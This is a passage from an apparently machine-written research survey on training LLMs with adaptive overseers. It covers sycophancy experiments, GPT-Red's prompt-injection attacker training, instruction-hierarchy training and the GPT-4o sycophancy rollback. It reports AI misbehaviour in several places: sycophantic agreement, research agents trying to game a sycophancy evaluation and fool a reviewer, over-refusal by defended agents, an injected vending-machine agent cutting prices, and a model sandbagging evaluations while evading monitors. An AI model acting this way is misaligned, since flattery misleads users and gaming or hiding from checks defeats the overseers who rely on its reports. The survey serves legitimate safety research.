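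Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, uses "scaffolding" to mean extra turns of conversation after the model has answered. The models are not trained, and the extra turns don't give them help that later fades. Six models judged whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine, and then the user asked, "Are you sure? Please reconsider your answer." Between 4% and 11% of the answers changed.

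When the user took the opposite view, between 15.5% and 34% of answers changed. Each change either made a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. On average, 19.4% of trials went from right to wrong and 6.1% from wrong to right. Those figures imply that accuracy fell by about 13 points, but Jittham reports a fall of 6.3, so at least one set of figures must be wrong. The effect has the same direction in all six models, but its size is uncertain.

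How a user makes a claim also affects how often models agree inappropriately. Across 14 models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested, the rate averaged 34.2% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when the user seemed open to it.

### The closest test of the worry

No published experiment appears to have trained a model on hints with reinforcement learning and then measured its sycophancy. The nearest evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) trained Gemma 2B Instruct on conversations in which a user proposes the greatest common divisor of two numbers and is always right. The model learned to praise the user, confirm the answer and then work through the calculation. Afterwards, it also confirmed wrong answers. For example, a user might claim that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, when it is 6.

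This is evidence that a model can learn inappropriate agreement from examples in which agreeing is always correct. It is weaker evidence about hints. The model copied written replies that began with praise, so it may have learned to flatter users rather than trust them. The user also supplied a complete answer, while many hints suggest only a method.

A closer test could keep these problems, drop the praise, and reward only correct final answers. One copy of the model would train without suggestions, another with suggestions that are always right, and a third with some right and some wrong. A new user would then make both right and wrong claims to all three. If only the second copy became more likely to agree, reliable help would be the likely cause.

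### Unaided practice and wrong hints

Existing systems such as AutoScaffold already include unaided practice, but nobody measured its effect on sycophancy. In principle, the student could learn to solve problems alone and still accept whatever a prompt suggests.

Rewarding the overseer for the student's unaided performance should reduce reliance on hints, but the student still never has to disagree with anyone, so its training doesn't cover the second row of the test either.

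Deliberately wrong hints would add that row to training. In a rollout group with a wrong hint, attempts that follow it fail and attempts that reject it can succeed, so GRPO would reinforce rejecting it. The calculation above also suggests using such hints on tasks the student can often solve alone, because fewer hints need to be wrong before checking them is worthwhile. If the student would solve a task alone 10% of the time, more than half the hints would have to be wrong. The threshold falls to 10% at a pass rate of 50%, and to just over 1% at a pass rate of 90%.

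An adaptive overseer could therefore give reliable help on difficult tasks and save most of its wrong hints for tasks the student has nearly mastered. This fits the rule of helping a weak student and challenging a strong one, but the student could learn to reject advice whenever it is confident, even if its answer is wrong. To prevent this, the overseer would also have to correct some of the student's confident mistakes. This reasoning still needs to be tested in a training experiment.

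### Labelling help as help

Wichers and colleagues reduced sycophancy without changing the replies in their training data. In their method, inoculation prompting, they added an instruction such as "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to each training prompt and removed it when they tested the model. They argue that when the prompt already tells the model to agree, training is less likely to make agreement a general habit.

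Most instructions asserting that the user was right reduced sycophancy, both on the original problems and on other tasks. Many of them slightly lowered accuracy on the original problems. The method was sensitive to wording. Changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" made it much less effective, and instructions to praise the user mostly didn't reduce agreement with wrong answers.

This suggests that an overseer should label its hints. A sentence such as "The following hint is correct" might teach the student to trust hints with that label rather than every claim in a prompt. Xia and colleagues had a reason to avoid such labels, since introducing their hints with a set phrase raised hint reliance. An experiment would have to show whether labels reduce later sycophancy enough to justify the extra reliance.

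Warnings after training are a poor substitute. Telling Wichers and colleagues' finished model that the user might be wrong reduced its sycophancy only slightly. In one of Mehta's experiments, models followed wrong hints more often when instructed to look for hints and state whether to follow them (53.2% of the time, versus 29.5% without the instructions), although the questions in the two conditions weren't matched.

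### Teaching a model to accept good advice too

A remedy that teaches only disagreement could produce the stubborn student in the table. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues reduced sycophancy with synthetic training examples. Their arithmetic test checked only whether models would disagree with wrong sums, so a model that contradicted every user could have passed. They left out correct sums because models, especially small ones, couldn't consistently recognise them even when no user expressed an opinion.

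Training for both would mean rewarding the student for accepting correct hints and rejecting wrong ones. Yao and colleagues give some reason to think one model could do this. They wanted a model to keep firm answers when an objection contains no reason, to weigh sources by credibility, and to change its mind less readily the firmer its answer is. None of their checkpoints had all three properties, but each property appeared in at least one.

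Shapira and colleagues propose a narrower correction, which subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. In the earlier example, a penalty of 0.5, equal to the reward gap, keeps agreement at 20%. They prove that this correction prevents agreement from rising while changing the trained model as little as possible. Their own evidence is theoretical, but they cite an earlier experiment in which a similar penalty worked. The method requires a reliable way to detect agreement and to know which beliefs are false. An overseer that writes its own wrong hints would at least know that those hints are false.

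Consistency training, which teaches a model to give similar outputs to related prompts, is less promising if the model is already sycophantic. One version takes the model's response to a question, such as what the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 is, and trains the model to give the same response when the user adds that the answer must be 14. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied this and six other versions to models that had become sycophantic through training with users who were always right.

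Every version increased sycophancy more often than it reduced it, and the share of runs that improved ranged from 12% to 42% depending on the version. Africa and Mani argue that consistency training reinforces behaviour that is already stable, as this sycophancy was. Alex Irpan and colleagues reported in 2025 that consistency training helps stop sycophancy, so the starting model may matter a great deal. The method's aim also has a limit, because a student whose answers never change when a user makes a suggestion can't benefit from a correct suggestion.

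### AI agents that search for remedies

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used AI agents to search for remedies. For each of ten failures, including sycophancy, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tested them on a small model. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. The agents couldn't copy answers from a stronger model or use data from the tests.

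For sycophancy, the small model was Qwen3.5-2B, and 98% of the proposed methods trained it on its own non-sycophantic answers. The leading method also beat the original model on a held-out test in which users build false assumptions into their questions and push back over several turns. It did better than experienced human researchers' ideas, although the researchers couldn't revise them after seeing results. In two later runs on sycophancy, the full system closed only 23.3% and 29.4% of the gap between the original model's scores and perfect ones.

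These agents act somewhat like an overseer, since they measure a weakness and choose training to address it. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Later training with reliable hints could undo those gains. The tests of general ability covered knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, so they wouldn't show whether the model had become worse at accepting valid corrections.

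The agents also sometimes tried to cheat. One considered putting wrong beliefs into its training prompts because that was "exactly what the sycophancy_eval does", and planned to vary the wording so that a reviewer would approve it. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts and excluded those attempts. An overseer whose goal is a sycophancy score would need similar supervision and a test it never sees.

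### When challenges teach the wrong lesson

Constant challenges could make a student stubborn, because if every objection during training is wrong, ignoring objections always earns the reward. The CHASE defender learned something similar when it began refusing harmless requests because they involved fiction. That result is about refusals, so it applies to factual disagreements only by analogy.

Challenges could also teach a student to give in. Suppose the student is right 70% of the time, and the overseer asks "Are you sure?" after 80% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. A challenged answer is then wrong 77% of the time, so it makes sense for the student to reconsider. If users later ask the same question equally often after right and wrong answers, a challenged answer is wrong only 30% of the time, and a student that responds as it learned to in training will give up too many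 right answers.

An overseer can prevent this by challenging right and wrong answers equally often. The model then couldn't infer from "Are you sure?" alone whether its answer was right, and only an objection with a reason would justify a change.

The overseer should measure how strongly the student was pushed to change its answers, as well as how many it changed. Reinforcement learning that makes the student more certain could reduce the number of changed answers without making it better at judging claims, and the overseer would mistake this firmness for resistance to sycophancy. That firmness would also make the student's errors harder to correct later.

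### When the student recognises the overseer's mode

An overseer that alternates between help and challenge may teach the student to recognise which is happening. If correct hints always appear in one format and wrong claims always come from a "user", the student can follow the hints and reject the claims without checking either. It would score well during training, but this habit could fail with real users, whose claims may be right or wrong.

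Models can learn this kind of conditional behaviour. Inoculation prompting works because a model behaves differently with an instruction than without it. How often a model agrees with a claim also depends heavily on where the claim appears. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, models trained beyond the base stage adopted a wrong "I think the answer is X" on 12% to 52% of questions when it came with the question, and on 61% to 100% when it came as a reply to their answer. An overseer that tested the student only with claims that came with the question would badly underestimate how often it adopts wrong answers.

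Neither result shows a student deliberately behaving well because it has recognised a test. In their work on larger models, Chen and colleagues therefore also rejected methods that made a model more likely to notice it was being evaluated.

The overseer can make its modes harder to recognise by giving right and wrong claims the same wording, sources and positions. This conflicts with labelling reliable hints, which makes help recognisable on purpose. With either approach, the overseer can test the student by presenting a wrong hint in the format usually used for help and a right correction in the format usually used for challenges. A student that accepts the wrong hint and rejects the right correction has learned to respond to the format instead of judging the claim.

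## What developers report from models in use

Most of the students in the training experiments had fewer than 15 billion parameters, and researchers trained them only to test a method. Companies that release models have published accounts of their own training, which is often on a much larger scale. None of these accounts describes an overseer that switches between helping and attacking. OpenAI's accounts discuss attacks, and a report from the company Zyphra discusses difficulty. OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o shows what can happen when users' approval becomes part of the reward.

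### An attacker trained against many defenders

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained with about as much computing power as it uses for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes earlier work of the same kind on a browser agent. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and mainly learned prompt injection. It learned both indirect injections, the hidden instructions that Li and Zhao studied, and direct injections, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions.

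OpenAI built most of the practice tasks from ones it already used to train its models. Each round works as follows:

1. The system picks a task, a defender and a harmful goal, such as leaking simulated private data. It also picks the one place that GPT-Red may edit, usually the result of a single tool call.
2. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the response and revises the attack. It then submits a final version.
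3. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, and these earn nothing.
4. The defender continues its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red's reward depends on whether the attack achieves its goal, and the defender's on whether it ignores the attack and finishes the task.
5. Both models learn from their rewards.

A defender that stops using its tools would fail the original task, so this training discourages the needless refusals that Li and Zhao found in defended agents.

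In early trials by Wallace and colleagues, an attacker facing a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. They found that a varied group of defenders, especially ones that resisted different kinds of attack, pushed the attacker to look for each defender's own weaknesses. They trained one attacker against nine fixed defenders, then replayed each defender's attacks on the other eight. Some failed, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them. They give no figures for the single-defender trials, so the size of the effect is unknown. An overseer with only one student could try the same remedy by keeping earlier versions of that student as extra defenders.

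In a smaller experiment, OpenAI trained a small GPT-5 model against three kinds of attacker. The model improved fastest and became most robust when trained against an attacker that kept learning. It did less well when trained against fixed attackers, whether or not they could test their attacks first. This agrees with Self-RedTeam's results and conflicts with MAGIC's. However, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), GPT-Red had finished training before it generated attacks for GPT-5.6, so it wasn't learning from GPT-5.6's defences. The experiment therefore supports the way OpenAI made GPT-Red more than the way it trained GPT-5.6.

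### Weaker attacks for training, stronger ones for testing

Wallace and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.6 had learned to resist attacks that were not in its training data. They measured how often each attack in a set from GPT-Red succeeded against a defender, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for evaluation. They also held back all agentic coding tasks and one dataset from each kind of task. By the end of training, GPT-5.6 withstood more than 50% of the attacks in each held-out set, and 89% in the best case.

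This is some of the most direct evidence that practice on milder attacks can carry over to harsher ones, which matters for an overseer that starts a weak student on mild attacks. It doesn't show that starting mild is better, because no other copy of GPT-5.6 trained on the stronger half or on a random half. Wallace and colleagues also don't describe a rule for making the attacks stronger as GPT-5.6 improved. Attacks that were weak against the defender they used for the ranking may not have been weak against GPT-5.6.

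They also repeated a public exercise in indirect prompt injection. GPT-Red found a successful attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, while human red-teamers had succeeded in 13%. Fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts against GPT-5.6 succeeded. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives average success rates for indirect attacks of 3.77% on the Sol version of GPT-5.6, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna. Sol's rate for direct injections was about 0.05%.

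These rates look much better than the held-out results partly because the held-out sets include attacks chosen for their past success, whereas the exercise averages over all of GPT-Red's attempts. An average per attempt also understates a persistent attacker's chance of success. If every attempt had an independent 3.77% chance, an attacker with 20 attempts would succeed at least once 54% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others.

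GPT-5.6 may also be better prepared for GPT-Red than for an unfamiliar attacker, since it trained on GPT-Red's attacks. It withstood every human-written attack from the same exercise, apart from one that the grader misjudged, but people wrote those attacks against earlier models. A harder test would let people revise their attacks against GPT-5.6, as OpenAI did with a smaller model.

### Rewards that a program can check

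In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained the smaller model, GPT-5-Mini, to follow the instruction hierarchy, which gives priority to instructions from the system, then the developer, then the user, and finally tools. Each task contains a trusted instruction, such as to include the word "kiwi" in the response, and a gap where an attacker model writes a less trusted message. A short Python program then checks whether the response still follows the trusted instruction. The instructions are deliberately easy, so that a failure mostly reflects which source GPT-5-Mini obeyed.

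The attacker's weights never change, but its attacks adapt because it tests each one on the current defender and revises it within a fixed number of tries. As the defender improves, the attacker has to find harder attacks. An overseer therefore gets some of the benefit of a learning attacker without having to train one.

Average robustness on 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Guo and colleagues also paid red-teamers to attack the models and let them keep revising their attempts. The red-teamers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained model (52 compared with 33).

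Some of the training tasks penalise over-refusal. For example, the trusted message might give the student a password and state that it isn't confidential, so refusing to reveal it counts as a failure. The table shows the results when Guo and colleagues left out parts of the training set. All figures are percentages, and higher is better, including on the over-refusal tests.

| Training tasks | Robustness | Over-refusal tests | Safety | Helpfulness |
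|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 94.1 | 95.0 | 95.7 | 77.3 |
| Without the tasks that penalise over-refusal | 95.7 | 83.1 | 97.4 | 61.3 |
| Also without the tasks that have a single instruction | 92.4 | 89.9 | 95.7 | 75.1 |

Without the tasks that penalise over-refusal, the student became slightly more robust and much less helpful. Removing the single-instruction tasks as well restored most of the helpfulness, perhaps because a student can pass many of those tasks, such as keeping a password secret, by refusing to answer. An overseer can therefore cause over-refusal through its choice of tasks, even if the attacker stays the same. With the full set of tasks, a score meant to reflect users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

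Another result from Guo and colleagues resembles the expertise reversal effect in human learners. They tested several safeguards for a model in use, such as repeating the trusted instruction after the untrusted message. Most made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust, but they helped the trained model much less, reduced its capability more, and in some cases made it less robust. The safeguards weren't part of training, so the result only suggests that an overseer should check whether its reminders still help.

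Guo and colleagues suspect that rewards checked by a program may be necessary when attacker and defender both learn, because otherwise both could drift from the real goal. GPT-Red's training partly fits this advice. Programs check the direct injections, while attempts to obtain harmful content are scored against written criteria. But attackers can exploit programs too. In one example from Wallace and colleagues, the defender is told not to use emojis, symbols or pictograms, and a harmless request for a response in Chinese makes it fail the check. Their attackers often used ambiguous cases like this. An overseer that counted them as successful attacks would underestimate the defender and train it to avoid harmless behaviour.

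### Keeping problems at the right difficulty

Zyphra's ZAYA1-8B is a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, of which it uses about 0.7 billion for each token. Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*, control difficulty in two ways. Between the main stages of reinforcement learning, they run the current model on the training problems and remove those it solves too often. Within one stage, which uses 400 of RLVE's puzzle generators, a scheduler adjusts the difficulty as the model learns. RLVE's original rule can only make puzzles harder, but this one works in both directions:

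1. Before the stage begins, the scheduler estimates the difficulty at which the model would pass half its attempts. It does this separately for each generator, with the same kind of curve that SEELE uses for hints.
2. Training starts at that difficulty, with 16 attempts at each puzzle.
3. If more than 70% of the attempts pass, the difficulty rises by one level.
4. If every attempt fails, the difficulty falls by one level.

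The puzzles therefore get harder only after at least 12 passes in a group, and easier only after 16 failures. If attempts are independent, a model with a true pass rate of 50% would get harder puzzles after 4% of groups, so the rule avoids most needless changes. A model with a pass rate of 10% would get easier ones after 19% of groups. That may be slow, but nearly all the other groups still give a training signal.

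Washbourne and colleagues at Zyphra score each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing the result by that average. GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation instead. With their method, one success among 16 attempts scores 15 instead of about 3.9, and one failure among 16 scores −1 instead of −3.9. Difficult puzzles produce much larger updates than easy ones, so the best starting point may be harder than the 50% they chose. The same scoring would suit safety training poorly because it gives less weight to rare failures.

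Washbourne and colleagues could usually trace a training plateau to one of three causes. The problems were too easy, the model had no realistic chance of solving them within its limits, or flaws in the data or checker made a shortcut easier than real reasoning. A scheduler can detect the first two from pass rates near 100% or 0%. A shortcut is harder to detect because it raises the pass rate, just as real improvement would.

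ZAYA1-8B's training adapts the problems rather than giving temporary hints. Some prompts include the final parts of earlier attempts at a problem, but this help isn't temporary, because the model can receive the same kind of prompt in use.

### When approval became a reward

Chatbots also need reinforcement learning on requests that have no answer key, and users' reactions are an obvious substitute for one. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that relied more heavily on those reactions. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI could see by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

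OpenAI first wrote, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called that post "relatively thin" and welcomed the longer account that followed, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). There, OpenAI explains that its training combines several reward signals. The GPT‑4o update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

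A small change in the reward's weights can reverse which response training favours. Suppose an accurate response scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval counts for 30% of the reward, the accurate response gets the higher reward, 0.68 to 0.62. If approval counts for 40%, the flattering one does, 0.66 to 0.64. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published its weights.

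OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Those user tests relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and preferences between responses, so they partly measured the same approval that training had rewarded. No test that OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update.

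Afterwards, OpenAI committed to treating behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user tests look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, gave more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an optional trial phase for some updates. It also said it would revise its training and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

The GPT-4o update matters for supportive oversight because a supportive overseer also needs a sign that its support is working, and approval is easy to collect. If the student earns rewards for pleasing its overseer, the overseer may count growing agreement as progress. Bhattacharjee and colleagues produced a similar effect in a small model by rewarding supportiveness. GPT-4o shows that a model with such a problem can pass a large company's tests and reach the public. The update wasn't a scaffolding experiment, however, because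 the model received no hints, nobody adjusted support to its competence, and the users who rated it weren't trying to teach it.

Tests before release and tests with users can disagree. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the versions released in August, reports that Sol scored 90.1% on simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 96.7% for the model it replaced. Trials with real users showed no increase in undesirable responses, so OpenAI released Sol and said it would investigate the difference. This was a better reason to release a model than OpenAI had in 2025, because these trials measured undesirable responses rather than approval. The document has no section on sycophancy, though it reports tests of whether the model encourages emotional reliance.

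### Which change made the difference

Large-scale reports can reveal failures that a small experiment would miss, but they are much less useful for working out why a model improved. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red got the AI agent running a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut prices and cancel a customer's order. GPT-4o's sycophancy became clear only after OpenAI released the model in a service with 500 million weekly users.

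GPT-5.6 withstood 95.9% of one difficult family of direct injections, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. But GPT-5.6 is several versions newer and may differ in many ways besides its training on GPT-Red's attacks. The versions in between don't provide a clean comparison either, because OpenAI had already trained them on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors. Wallace and colleagues say this practice began with GPT-5.2, while OpenAI says it began with GPT-5.3.

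It is also unclear whether ordinary use suffers. OpenAI states in its post that GPT-5.6 kept its normal capabilities and didn't refuse more legitimate requests, but gives no figures. The omission matters because several academic defenders became less useful in ways that only some tests detected.

ZAYA1-8B's accuracy on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition rose from 68.3% before reinforcement learning to 89.1% after it. The puzzle stage accounted for 400 of the 1,480 reasoning training steps. Other stages trained the model directly on mathematics and code, and most of them also rewarded shorter solutions. Washbourne and colleagues didn't test the stages separately, so it is unclear how much the scheduler contributed or whether a fixed order of difficulty would have worked as well.

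OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as much more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol to both jailbreaks and prompt injections. The overview attributes the jailbreak improvement to "new robustness safety training techniques" but doesn't describe them. OpenAI also changed the data and grading used in Astra's training.

Guo and colleagues show that a developer can run informative comparisons, at least on a smaller model. For a large one, it would take less compute to copy the model partway through training, as Zhang and colleagues did with AutoScaffold's student, and continue one copy with the adaptive scheduler and another with a fixed schedule.

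Such a comparison also needs tests that the model hasn't already mastered. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol and the older GPT-5.5 Instant both scored 100% on OpenAI's standard test of known injection attacks through connected services, such as email. An overseer using that test would have stopped attacking both models, even though GPT-Red could reliably break GPT-5.5.

A capable student may also be able to fail on purpose without being caught. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on evaluations without the monitors detecting it. Astra was better aligned than its predecessor in OpenAI's other tests, and the company has not reported that Astra deliberately underperforms unprompted during training.
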